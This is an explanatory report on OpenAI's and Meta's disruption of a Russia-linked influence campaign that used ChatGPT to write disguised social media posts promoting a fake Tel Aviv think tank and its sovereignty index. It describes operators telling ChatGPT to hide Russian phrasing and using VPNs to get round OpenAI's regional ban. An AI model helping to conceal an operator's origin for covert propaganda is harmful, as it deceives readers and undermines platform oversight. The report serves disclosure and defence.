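# The International Burke Institute and the Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts that promoted it

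## What OpenAI announced

The International Burke Institute (IBI) is a self-described "expert community" with an address in Tel Aviv, Israel. Its website has research papers, profiles of scholars and a ranking of countries by sovereignty. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users had promoted the institute on social media. The company said the accounts very likely originated in Russia.

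In its announcement, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI said the people behind the accounts (the operators) wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English. The comments then appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The operators also told ChatGPT to hide any phrasing that might mark them as Russian. OpenAI called the accounts a "cluster" but did not say how many there were or on what day it closed them.

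As far as OpenAI could tell, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts that sent readers to articles on the institute's website. They also promoted the institute's ranking, the Burke Sovereignty Index, which OpenAI read as favourable to Russia. One operator also generated German-language Telegram posts against Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. OpenAI said that its models had not generated the articles on the website, and nearly all of those it sampled were copies of texts that other people had published elsewhere.

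### Why the case drew notice

OpenAI had banned Russian influence accounts before, but it said that no earlier Russia-linked operation it had disrupted had gone to "such elaborate lengths". The posts directed readers to what looked like a working research body, with experts, papers and a ranking of its own. In July 2026 the institute's list of experts included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

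Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* came to a similar judgement. Brandt used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt wrote that the campaign's reach was modest, and that OpenAI itself rated it low on a six-step scale of how far such operations spread, but that it was notable how much the operators could point to. The Council also had a stake in the story, because the institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had ever heard of the institute.

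OpenAI's comparison covers only the Russian operations that OpenAI has caught. Other investigators have also found invented research bodies. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how a Russian state-linked organisation and a Russian public relations firm ran opinion surveys in Moldova under the name of a fictitious institute, "vocepentru / rvm". The questions were often emotionally charged and leading, and the organisers advertised the answers as if they were trustworthy statistics.

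### Influence operations, think tanks and VPNs

OpenAI defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or their intentions. The concealment makes an operation covert, whether its argument is true, false or a matter of taste. When a Russian embassy argues under its own name that Germany has lost its independence, readers can discount the argument accordingly, but they lose that chance when it appears to come from an Israeli institute or an ordinary American on Substack.

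Meta applies much the same standard to what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people about who they are. It removes these networks for the deception, regardless of what they post. By Meta's count, Russia has been the most frequent source, with 53 networks since the company began publishing its findings, compared with 41 from Iran and 14 from China.

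A think tank studies public policy and publishes the results for officials, journalists and the general reader. Its products range from long reports to rankings that reduce a complicated subject to one number per country, which a reporter can quote in a sentence. Hardly anyone who quotes such a number redoes the research behind it. People rely instead on outward signs such as well-known names on the staff list, footnotes, a stated method and some distance from any government. Copying those signs takes far less work than doing the research. The copy is useful to a propagandist because, as the Israeli news site Ynet explained in *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*, a user can point to a "study" from an institute with an international name instead of sharing an openly pro-Kremlin post.

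404 Media reported on a similar effort by Israel in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Israel pays for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which the American advertising firm Piro runs. Piro published more than 100 articles in the institute's first month, apparently so that chatbots would draw on them and give answers more favourable to Israel.

OpenAI reported that the operators also used virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location. OpenAI does not allow people in Russia to use its models. A company can enforce a rule like that by checking the internet address from which each user connects, because addresses correspond roughly to countries. A VPN gets around this check by sending the user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so a person in Moscow can appear to be connecting from Amsterdam. Account holders in Russia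 would have needed VPNs to use ChatGPT, as The Jerusalem Post noted in *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. Many people use VPNs for privacy or to reach news sites that their government blocks, so a VPN connection is weak evidence of anything by itself. OpenAI did not explain how it traced the accounts to Russia despite the VPNs.

### What an AI company can see and do

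OpenAI's investigators could examine how the operators' posts were produced, while someone who came across one on LinkedIn could see only the post and the profile. An AI company can hold the prompt (the request that the user typed), the output (the text or image that the model returned) and account data such as sign-up details, connection addresses and times of use. In this case the prompts were in Russian and included the instruction to hide Russian origins, and a reader could not have learned either fact from a finished English comment.

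Account records can also connect activities that look separate in public. OpenAI could see that one ChatGPT user who generated material about the institute also had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries, in Russian, of what those channels were doing. Some of the channels occasionally mentioned the institute, which an outsider could have noticed.

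OpenAI's records cover only its own service, so they don't include text that an operator writes by hand or with another company's model. The company found online traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. Meta has different records, which showed, for instance, that the people running the network on Facebook and Instagram paid for their advertisements mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

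An AI company that finds such accounts can close them, which cuts the users off from the model at least until they open new ones. But it cannot remove their old posts, which stay up unless the social media companies act, or take down a website on someone else's server. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez of the magazine Fortune noted in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that the institute's site was still online two days after the announcement. Brandt found that new material was still being posted there the week after.

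The company can also publish what it found. OpenAI first did so in May 2024, when it announced that it had removed operations tied to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, according to a report by the radio station Michigan Public, *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covered two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. For now, each company decides whether to publish the cases it finds. Brandt wants AI companies to report regularly, as social media companies have learned to do over the past decade, because AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss. Regular reports would give journalists and academic researchers leads to follow and let other companies act on their own services.

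Meta found its part of the network after reviewing material that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had itself begun an earlier investigation, described in *Operation "Stop News"* (2024), after reading technical indicators that Meta had published about a Russian campaign.

### Timeline

- February 2025: someone registers the institute's website.
- September 2025 to May 2026: publication dates of the 36 articles that OpenAI later samples from the site.
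- 17 July 2026: the day for which OpenAI describes the site's list of experts.
- 25 August 2026: OpenAI announces the bans, and the French newspaper Le Monde reports on them.
- 26 August 2026: the institute issues a statement rejecting Le Monde's account.
- 27 August 2026: Meta publishes its report, which calls the institute a fabricated think tank.
- 14 September 2026: the news site International Business Times carries a contributor's article promoting the index.

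The cover of Meta's report gives only the month, so the full date comes from the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*. The September article, *The Burke Index* (2026), appeared in International Business Times almost three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It introduced the index as an attempt to measure a state's ability to make and carry out its own decisions, and linked to the institute's website.

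OpenAI's sample begins in September 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October. The archive saves pages only from time to time, so it may have missed the earliest articles, or the institute may have backdated them. Either way, the site was empty or nearly empty for more than half a year after it was registered.

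The site has changed since OpenAI examined it, so its live pages may no longer match OpenAI's examples. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that someone changed the byline on one copied article after the announcement, replacing the false author's name with a real author's.

### Who established what

OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside ChatGPT: the Russian prompts, the instruction to disguise the language, the use of VPNs and the link between the accounts and particular posts. Its findings about the website rest on public pages, so anyone can compare an article from the institute with the original.

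Meta reported that the network on Facebook and Instagram originated in Russia, used invented people with AI-generated faces, and aimed at Western audiences, above all in France. Meta wrote that the operation had created the think tank as its central tactic. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that the institute "appeared" to be the core of the operation and leaving open how everyone connected with it was related to the operators. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. Meta's finding is a partial check on OpenAI's because Meta had its own records, although OpenAI had told it where to look.

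Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published its underlying account data. OpenAI released a written report with screenshots. Meta gave totals for the accounts it removed and posted threat indicators (technical traces that help identify a network) on GitHub. Outsiders can use those traces to look for related activity, but they cannot reproduce how either company linked the accounts to Russia.

Journalists have added evidence, largely by contacting people on the institute's list of experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reached one American professor who denied any association with the institute. Josef Šlerka of the Czech outlet Investigace.cz (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, got the same answer from a professor in Brno. These denials do not depend on either company's data. They are evidence about how the institute treated scholars' names, but they do not settle whether Russia controlled it.

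Much of the other coverage retells OpenAI's announcement, with some details changed. Fortune reported that 34 of the 36 sampled articles were credited to the wrong authors; OpenAI had said that 34 were copied and that the credits were false in some cases. Ynet reported that the operators used ChatGPT to draft articles as well as comments, although OpenAI had ruled out its models as the source of the articles on the site. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body that keeps a database of harm involving AI, lists the case as an AI incident in *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign*. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from press coverage.

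## How the operators used ChatGPT and fake accounts

### From a Russian prompt to an English post

OpenAI published screenshots of two finished texts, a LinkedIn post and a Substack comment, but quoted none of the prompts used to generate them. Readers can still follow a typical post from start to finish using OpenAI's general description.

An operator connected to ChatGPT through a VPN and asked in Russian for a short social media post, usually in English, promoting an article on the institute's website. OpenAI did not say whether the operators pasted in the whole article or only described its subject. They also told ChatGPT to hide any sign that a Russian had written the text. The post then appeared on one of the five platforms. Readers who followed it to the institute's website found what looked like a piece of research.

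People who write in a second language tend to carry over habits from their first. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so Russian speakers often omit or misplace them in English. Similar mistakes have appeared in earlier campaigns. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes a network, linked to people in Russia, that used the company's models to write Telegram comments about politics in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. OpenAI chose the name partly because the network kept posting ungrammatical English. Access to ChatGPT therefore does not guarantee correct English.

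OpenAI described a request to conceal the writer's origin. When the text is published under the name of an institute in Tel Aviv, that is harder to explain innocently than a request to make English sound natural, which many Russian speakers make for unsuspicious reasons. But the two requests can differ by only a few words, and outsiders have only OpenAI's paraphrase.

The operators seem to have worked by hand, while other groups have automated much more. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked case in which users asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there. They also had it extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Meta found a commercial operation in Israel that had connected its fake accounts to an AI company's model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The accounts could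 then comment in bulk, with each comment tailored to the post it answered. OpenAI reported nothing like this from the operators who promoted the institute, and called their output "isolated promotional posts".

### Branded accounts and apparent readers

Some of the accounts that carried the posts had the institute's name and logo. The deception was about who wrote the posts and what the institute was. Organisations routinely promote their own articles, and many now use ChatGPT to write the announcements.

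Other accounts looked like those of ordinary people who liked the institute's work. OpenAI called them "likely inauthentic" and noted that they mainly posted the institute's articles. It also found text from the operators' ChatGPT sessions on these accounts, so the operators must either have run them or passed the text to whoever did. A real admirer could have shared the articles every day but would not have had the operators' unpublished text. OpenAI did not name these accounts or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot check whether any belonged to a real person.

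When an institute's own account recommends its article, readers take it as advertising, but the same recommendation from an apparent stranger can pass for a reader's opinion. The disguise was weak, because anyone who opened the stranger's profile would have found little except links to one institute.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write replies to real users' posts on Substack, a newsletter platform where readers can comment on posts. The replies covered a range of topics. The institute's own account published them, and they typically asked people to follow its channel. A new account with few followers is more likely to be noticed when it replies to someone else's post, because that writer's readers are already there.

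A reply also has to fit the post it answers, so the operators presumably gave ChatGPT the post or at least its gist. Language models write such replies well, a task that used to take a fluent writer some time. The Substack users had no reason to suspect anything beyond self-promotion, because the operators openly named the institute that the account represented.

### The Telegram channels

The operators used Telegram for much more than promoting the institute. Telegram is a messaging app where channel owners can broadcast to any number of subscribers, usually without giving their names. One operator had ChatGPT write posts in German that opposed Ukraine, the EU and the German government and argued for better relations with Russia. The posts went to a channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck").

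Ynet, drawing on the German magazine Der Spiegel, reported that the channel's recent headlines included "What Is NATO Hiding From Us?" and "Europe's Inevitable Downfall". OpenAI did not say which of the channel's posts came from ChatGPT, so a person may have written these two.

OpenAI had described a similar method a year earlier in *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025), which reported on accounts that appeared to come from Russia. They wrote in German about Germany's 2025 election and criticized the United States and NATO. Their texts appeared on X and on a Telegram channel called Nachhall von Helgoland ("echo of Helgoland"). OpenAI did not connect that case with the institute. The resemblance shows only that German-language Telegram channels were an established outlet for such material before anyone used ChatGPT to promote the Burke index.

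Lahme Ente was also among the dozen channels for which a second operator had ChatGPT draw logos. One ChatGPT user therefore worked on the channel's posts and another on its logo, and both also promoted the institute, which is good evidence that they belonged to one project. Two strangers with similar opinions would be unlikely to work on the same German channel, even if both shared the institute's articles.

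The logos are weaker evidence about the other eleven channels. Someone who designs a channel's logo is probably helping to set it up or run it, and OpenAI called all twelve the operation's channels. But OpenAI reported that ChatGPT wrote posts only for Lahme Ente. People may have written the posts on the other channels themselves, or used another company's model. The channels that mentioned the institute evidently covered other subjects too. OpenAI gave no founding dates, so it is unclear whether the operators had the channels or the institute first.

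One of the channels about the United States, American Observer, posed as an American news outlet and had a profile picture made by ChatGPT. Its description was in strange English that an American editor would have corrected. It promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", the last word possibly a misspelling of "hazy".

OpenAI did not say who wrote the description. ChatGPT rarely invents words, so somebody most likely wrote it without help or used a poor translation program, and evidently did not have ChatGPT correct it. Brandt wrote that the campaign promoted the institute without the language mistakes that used to give such efforts away. That may be true of the posts that ChatGPT wrote, but American Observer and some articles on the institute's website do contain language mistakes.

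### The Russian summaries

OpenAI did not explain why the second operator kept asking for Russian summaries of the channels' activity, so any explanation is an inference.

The summaries may have been a reading aid. Lahme Ente published in German, American Observer presented itself in English, and other channels dealt with France, Poland and Türkiye. A Russian speaker who looked after the appearance of all twelve channels could easily have been unable to read some of them. If colleagues or hired writers supplied the posts, a summary would have been the quickest way to keep track of what the channels were publishing.

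Or the summaries may have been meant for somebody else, such as a manager or a paying client who wanted to know what the channels had produced. People who run influence operations often have to account for their work, and several have used ChatGPT to do it. The users in OpenAI's China-linked case, who wanted code for logging in to social media, also asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who had the model edit work reports as well as write comments and draw cartoons against American trade policy.

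An Iranian case suggests that operators write such reports under pressure to show results. OpenAI described the case in October 2026 under the name Bogus Bylines. According to *Фальшивые журналисты и подставной исследовательский центр* (2026), a Russian-language account on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the operators commented on other people's posts, and most of these comments attracted little attention. In their reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had commented on, which made their own work look far more popular than it was. They presumably inflated the figures because someone was judging them by those numbers.

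Commercial contractors especially need to show results. In October 2025, OpenAI found that a Russian operation it calls "Stop News" looked like the work of a marketing company, and Meta has observed that influence operations increasingly hand work to freelancers and outside firms. If someone was paid to promote the institute, a client in Russia might have asked for the regular summaries in Russian.

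In the Chinese and Iranian cases, however, OpenAI identified the documents as reports. In the institute's case, it described only summaries and did not mention view counts, a recipient or a schedule. The operator might have used the summaries to decide what to post next. The repeated requests fit a routine duty better than curiosity, but they fit monitoring and planning about as well as reporting. If someone higher up did read the summaries, that person could have been a government official, a businessman or a team leader.

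### The people on Instagram

The fake accounts that Meta found on Instagram posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. The AI-generated faces in their profile photos also spoke to the camera in Reels, Instagram's short videos. The network attacked American institutions and European governments. It portrayed the European governments as lacking true sovereignty, and sovereignty is also the theme of the institute's index.

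Meta calls accounts like these "full-stack synthetic personas", meaning that the operators use AI to make a photo, videos of the same person, and background material such as a biography, research articles or graphics. Meta used this network as its example.

A fake profile used to consist of little more than a name and a portrait. Readers could often trace a stolen portrait with an image search, but this doesn't work on a generated face because there is no original to find. Still, a single portrait proves very little, and many people have learned to distrust it. A video of the same face moving and speaking is much more persuasive. The claimed profession also helps, since a supposed former official who says that a European government takes orders from Washington seems to be speaking from experience.

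Meta removed a separate network, run by the Russian state-linked organisation ANO Dialog, that tried to influence Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election. One of its personas was "Ani, 25", who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered honest opinions about Armenia. The network's AI-generated videos matched the profile photos, which Meta said would once have taken considerable manual effort. All the networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Meta's report used generative AI in some form. The institute's network differed from the simpler ones by combining several kinds of AI-generated material in the same invented person.

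In most of the cases that Meta reviewed, forensic analysis could still distinguish AI-generated video from real footage, but ordinary Instagram users don't carry out such analysis. Meta said it had found the networks in its report through signals such as how the accounts behaved and how they were connected, which remain even when the faces are convincing.

Meta did not say which AI tools had made the photos and videos. OpenAI had pointed Meta towards the network, but neither company has said that the photos and videos came from ChatGPT. The images OpenAI reported were logos and a profile picture for Telegram channels, and it did not mention Instagram, invented faces or videos.

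Influence operations often use more than one company's models. The "Stop News" group made videos with other companies' AI tools and put them on YouTube. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a probably Russian operation had used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other models. OpenAI may have seen the institute's promotional posts, while another company that has published nothing may hold the records of the talking faces.

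It is also unclear how the Instagram personas relate to the seemingly ordinary users OpenAI described. Meta reported that the network was also active on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and OpenAI had found its posts on Telegram and X. The same invented people may have appeared in both investigations, but confirming this would require matching individual accounts, which the two companies' written reports do not do.

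### What ChatGPT did not write

OpenAI ruled out its models as the source of the website's articles and country reports. The country reports discuss how sovereign a country is according to the index, and some compare two countries. OpenAI also did not report that anyone had used ChatGPT to calculate the index, design the website or draw up the list of experts.

The copied articles did not require AI, but another company's model could have written the country reports. Meta's description is consistent with this, because it lists research articles among the AI-generated materials for full-stack personas. But the list is general, joined by "and/or", and Meta did not say which items this network used.

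Several press accounts gave ChatGPT a larger role than this. According to the subheading of Brandt's article, ChatGPT was used to build the institute itself, along with its papers, index and list of experts. The article's text more accurately describes AI as a tool for promoting the institute, but it mentions AI-generated personas and video reels in the same sentence, so a reader could think ChatGPT had produced all of it. OpenAI had reported only the posts, and Meta had found the personas.

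Ynet wrongly reported that the operators used ChatGPT to draft articles. It also said they used it to "maintain consistent messaging". OpenAI reported neither use. Šlerka wrote that OpenAI had blocked the accounts that helped create the operation. That is fair if the operation includes the social media posts, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the institute.

In *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the cybersecurity writer Pierluigi Paganini (2026) described a familiar method in which the organisers build something that looks credible, fill it with content and then use social media to push people towards it. According to OpenAI's findings, the operators used ChatGPT for the last step. Paganini also wrote that the operation had not relied on "dramatic deepfakes", but Meta's report, published the same day, described talking videos of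 invented people.

In the Bogus Bylines case, by contrast, NEWSru.co.il reported that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit English-language articles for particular publications and to write the letters offering them to editors. They got almost 100 pieces published or reprinted under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found that the people who promoted the Burke institute had not used ChatGPT in this way for the website.

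## The institute's website and its copied papers

### What a visitor saw

The operators' posts led to the institute's website, which had much of what a real research institute would have. Šlerka describes analyses of international politics, country reports and a list of hundreds of experts. The experts had their own pages. One page that OpenAI reproduced had a photograph, an article dated January 2026 and the name of a supposed employer.

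The site also gave a street address in Tel Aviv, though a listed address does not show that anybody works there. After Le Monde called the institute a "real-fake Israeli think tank", the institute replied that it had chosen Israel because the country offered "a natural setting for independent thought", The Jerusalem Post reported. The site's domain ended in ".institute", and anyone can register such a domain without proof of academic standing.

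Brandt noted that the institute listed no founder or leader, and that its reply to Le Monde carried no person's name. Think tanks usually promote their directors, because donors and journalists want to know whom they are dealing with. A visitor who came to read one article probably would not have looked for a director, and would have seen plenty of other names.

### The 36 articles

OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to its experts, with publication dates from September 2025 to May 2026, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. It did not describe the other two, which may have been original or copied from sources the reviewers had not found.

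The copies made up 94% of the sample. How far that figure applies to all the articles linked to experts depends on how OpenAI chose the 36. If it picked them at random, a standard calculation called the Wilson interval gives a range for the true share. With p for the share in the sample (34/36), n for the number of articles (36) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

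This works out at 0.902 ± 0.083, or roughly 82% to 98%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The method suits small samples with a share close to 100%, for which the simpler textbook formula can give impossible results, such as an upper limit of 102% here.

OpenAI did not say that it chose the articles at random. Investigators who already distrust a site may open the most suspicious pages first, so the share among all the articles could be well below 82%. One person may also have filled several expert pages from the same few journals. The 36 articles would then provide less information than 36 independent draws, and the range should be wider.

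Bad luck in a random draw cannot explain why 34 of the 36 sampled articles were copies. If only half of the institute's articles had been copies, a random sample of that size would contain 34 or more about once in 100 million tries. Regardless of how OpenAI chose the sample, the institute had published at least 34 copied articles. The sample did not cover the country reports, so the 94% figure does not describe the whole site.

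OpenAI identified the originals of two of the copies and did not list the others, so outsiders cannot repeat the count exactly.

### Right names, wrong names and new dates

The institute left the real author's name on some of the texts it copied. Quiroz-Gutierrez found one such article, which Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, had written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The institute had posted it with a download link. The site also listed Aaronson as one of its experts, so readers would naturally have assumed that she had written the article for the institute, or had at least agreed to let it appear there.

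The institute credited other articles to the wrong people. For example, it attributed a study of migration governance, taken from the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science. False credits deny the real author recognition, make someone else answerable for claims they never made, and mislead readers who look up the supposed author's record to decide how far to trust the article.

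The dates on the copied articles could also mislead readers. According to OpenAI, the institute published all of the articles within nine months, although some were years old. The migration study came out in April 2025, but the copy was dated 21 January 2026. Unless a repost also gives the original date, old research looks new, and a site that only collects other people's work looks like a busy institute. OpenAI did not say whether the pages gave the original dates anywhere.

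An article could be both old and credited to a false author, as the migration study was. OpenAI did not count how many of the 34 copies had either fault. It wrote only that the copying was "sometimes with false attribution".

Other outlets also missed the distinction that Quiroz-Gutierrez missed. Ynet reported that all 34 articles had appeared under misleading or false attribution. The Israeli technology news site CTech described the sample correctly in *OpenAI exposes Russian campaign promoting fake Israeli "research institute"*, but left out the word "sometimes" when it summarised the copying. The mistake makes OpenAI's finding look easier to refute than it is, because a reader who believed that every credit was false could find Aaronson's article correctly credited and reject the whole finding.

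### Yunas Samad's article

Another falsely credited article is about Pakistan. Yunas Samad's *The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor* (2025) examined why a large programme of Chinese-backed power plants, roads and port works had achieved much less than its promoters promised. Samad blamed the military's hold on decisions, the lack of agreement among Pakistan's elites and secrecy that largely kept parliament out. The research included interviews in Islamabad and Lahore between 2018 and 2024, and fieldwork in the port city of Gwadar.

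Cambridge University Press published the article online on 7 July 2025. It identified Samad as an emeritus professor at the University of Bradford and a research fellow at LUMS, a university in Lahore. OpenAI found what appeared to be the same article on the institute's site, under the name of a professor at the University of Nottingham.

The Nottingham professor, whom OpenAI did not name, specialises in South Asian politics, so the false credit was much more believable than the one that presented a food scientist as an expert on migration. Readers who looked up the professor would have found a real scholar in the right field and had no reason to search further. Someone may have chosen the name with care, but a careless person or a faulty program could also have mixed up two specialists on the same region.

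Cambridge University Press had released Samad's article under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute a text if they properly cite the original. The institute could have legally published a copy with Samad's name and a reference to the original publication, but it broke the licence terms by crediting somebody else. The other copied articles may have had stricter licences, so copying some of them could have been a breach even with the right name attached.

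OpenAI thought the institute wanted to look more legitimate by filling its site with authentic work while obscuring where the work came from. All the known examples fit the idea that it used authentic work to look legitimate. Samad's article also fits the idea that it obscured its sources, but Aaronson's does not, because anyone who searched for Aaronson's name and the subject could easily have found the original.

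Samad's article was also an odd choice for pro-Russian propaganda. It criticises Pakistan's military and describes the disappointing results of a flagship project of China, one of Russia's closest partners. The institute probably valued it as real scholarship, footnoted and published by a university press. The institute could make its political argument in the country reports and the index, which would look more respectable next to articles like this one.

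### The "Svetofor coalition"

Some of the other texts on the site seem to be translations from a Slavic language. OpenAI published a screenshot of an article about Germany that mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". The writer meant the alliance of Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Greens that governed Germany from 2021 to 2024. The parties' colours are red, yellow and green, so Germans called it the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light".

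OpenAI concluded that a translation program had probably produced the phrase from a Slavic original. Someone writing in English would have used "traffic-light", and someone translating from German might have kept "Ampel", but neither would have been likely to use *svetofor*. Translation programs can translate the word, so it is a little surprising that this one didn't. Perhaps the author had put the nickname in quotation marks or capitalized it, and the program treated it as a proper name. Nobody seems to have read the English version closely before it went online.

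A passage that OpenAI quoted from another part of its evidence contains a similar oddity, which the company did not comment on. The text calls Germany "it" and then continues, "And she needs politicians whose first loyalty is to the German people". The words for "Germany" and "country" are both feminine in Russian, so a program could easily have translated a Russian pronoun as "she". This is a much weaker clue than *svetofor*, because translating from French would have the same effect and some English writers still call countries "she".

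The traffic-light error is good evidence that the draft was written in a Slavic language, though not necessarily Russian. OpenAI wrote that *svetofor* means "traffic light" in several Slavic languages, but the spelling matches Russian more closely than Ukrainian (*svitlofor*) or Bulgarian (*svetofar*). Even a Russian draft would not show that its author was in Russia. Many people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel speak Russian, and a genuine institute in Tel Aviv could have had a Russian-speaking author and a poor translation program. The case for a Russian origin depends much more on the account data that OpenAI and Meta hold.

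The error also does not show that the author wrote the article for the institute. Someone could have taken it from a Russian-language publication and machine-translated it, in which case a search for the English sentences would not have found the original. If the institute often did this, OpenAI would have undercounted the copies.

CTech reported that AI had not generated the country reports, which goes further than OpenAI's finding about its own models. Modern translation programs are a form of AI.

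### When the articles appeared

According to Ynet, the institute said it was founded in 2025, which is consistent with its website being registered in February of that year. The earliest articles in OpenAI's sample are dated September 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published before October in archived copies of the site.

Either the archive missed the September articles or the institute backdated them. An archived copy from September that includes the articles would confirm the institute's dates, and a copy from the end of the month without them would suggest backdating.

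The migration study came out in April 2025 and Samad's article in July, both after the site was registered. Whoever filled the site therefore copied recent research as well as texts that were years old, and cannot have copied the finished version of Samad's article from Cambridge University Press before July.

Even going by its own dates, the institute built up its collection quickly. By July 2026, less than a year after the earliest article in OpenAI's sample, the site had what OpenAI called "a wide array of research". A new think tank that commissioned and edited its own papers would normally have needed longer.

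### A library with "full source attribution"

The institute describes itself as a publisher of original research that also maintains an "open-access library of significant works by contemporary scholars of sovereignty", which would explain why it has so many texts by other people. It also promises "full source attribution". The Jerusalem Post quoted this description two days after OpenAI's announcement but did not say whether the institute had used the same words before anyone accused it of copying.

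If the site was a library, the 34 copies alone would not show wrongdoing. Libraries and research archives hold many works that first appeared elsewhere, and many scholars are glad when more people can read their articles for free. Calling the site a library could explain its copy of Aaronson's article, which had the right author and a download link, but not why the institute listed her as an expert.

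It cannot account for Samad's article, because full attribution has to include at least the author and the original publication, and the institute named the wrong author. The article also fits only loosely in a library of works on sovereignty, since Samad wrote mainly about how Pakistan's politicians and generals handled a development programme. Such a library could still include it, because it deals with military power and relations with China.

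The institute's claim to publish original research is harder to judge. The copies in OpenAI's sample do not rule it out, because the institute also published country reports and its own index, and OpenAI did not say that those were copied. But the expert pages presented articles from other publishers as if the experts had contributed them, so readers could not easily tell the original material from the library.

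Someone corrected the credit on the migration study after OpenAI's announcement, but it was still incomplete. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it now named Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute, who wrote the study with Meghan Benton and Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan.

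## How the sovereignty index works and what it was used to say

The Burke Sovereignty Index carried the institute's own name, while most of the papers in OpenAI's sample came from other publishers. Šlerka calls the index the institute's main product. The institute claims to have measured the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries, and ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth.

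The ranking is a composite index, meaning its compilers combine many measurements into one number per country. They must choose what to measure, convert unlike quantities such as warheads and school test results to a common scale, and decide how much each counts. Different choices can produce a different ranking from the same facts.

### Seven scores out of 100

Rachel Avraham, a writer based in Israel, explained the method in *Measuring Sovereignty in an Age of Strategic Illusions*, published by Foreign Policy Blogs. In *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*, she wrote as "an expert of the International Burke Institute" and said that "our teams" had worked on the index for the past year.

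According to Avraham, each country receives a score from 0 to 100 for seven kinds of sovereignty: political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military. The institute takes official statistics from bodies such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund and combines them with experts' ratings. The final score, with a maximum of 700, is "the arithmetic mean of statistical indicators and expert evaluation". An average of scores out of 100 can't reach 700, so Avraham presumably meant that the institute averages the two halves of each dimension and then adds up the seven results. If s is a dimension's statistical score and e is the experts' average rating, then

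dimension score = (s + e) / 2

total = the sum of the seven dimension scores

The contributor's article in International Business Times adds that each dimension has seven indicators, 49 in all. *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a paper presenting the index to academic readers, has the same seven dimensions. But its abstract describes expert assessment only as a supplement to public data and does not mention an equal split, so the source for the formula is Avraham's article.

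Avraham illustrated the cognitive sovereignty dimension with adult literacy and school mathematics results, informational sovereignty with China's closed network of domestic online platforms, and cultural sovereignty with heritage sites and museums. Political sovereignty seems to include a country's internal cohesion, because Avraham attributed the lower American score to polarisation, government shutdowns and declining public trust.

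Avraham gave totals for the United States and China for 2024–2025, and some of the scores behind them:

| Kind of sovereignty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Economic | not given | not given |
| Technological | 95.4 | 91.6 |
| Informational | not given | 93.2 |
| Cultural | not given | 95.1 |
| Cognitive | 95.4 | not given |
| Military | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Total | 650.9 | 649.1 |

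These figures are at least consistent with one another. The three missing American scores must add up to 276.3 and the two missing Chinese scores to 183.9. Each set averages about 92, close to the scores Avraham gave.

It is less clear that Avraham's statistics measure independence. The International Business Times contributor explained that importing something is not a weakness if the country can find another supplier. A country that buys gas from several sellers can manage without one of them, while a country with a single pipeline may have to do what the seller wants. This is a sensible way to think about dependence, but several of Avraham's statistics have little to do with it. Avraham objected that defence budgets measure a country's scale and not its autonomy, then cited a defence budget of $962 billion to explain the American military score. Avraham also supported China's cultural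 score with its 60 UNESCO heritage sites and more than 6,800 museums, which a large and ancient country would probably have whether or not it could resist foreign pressure.

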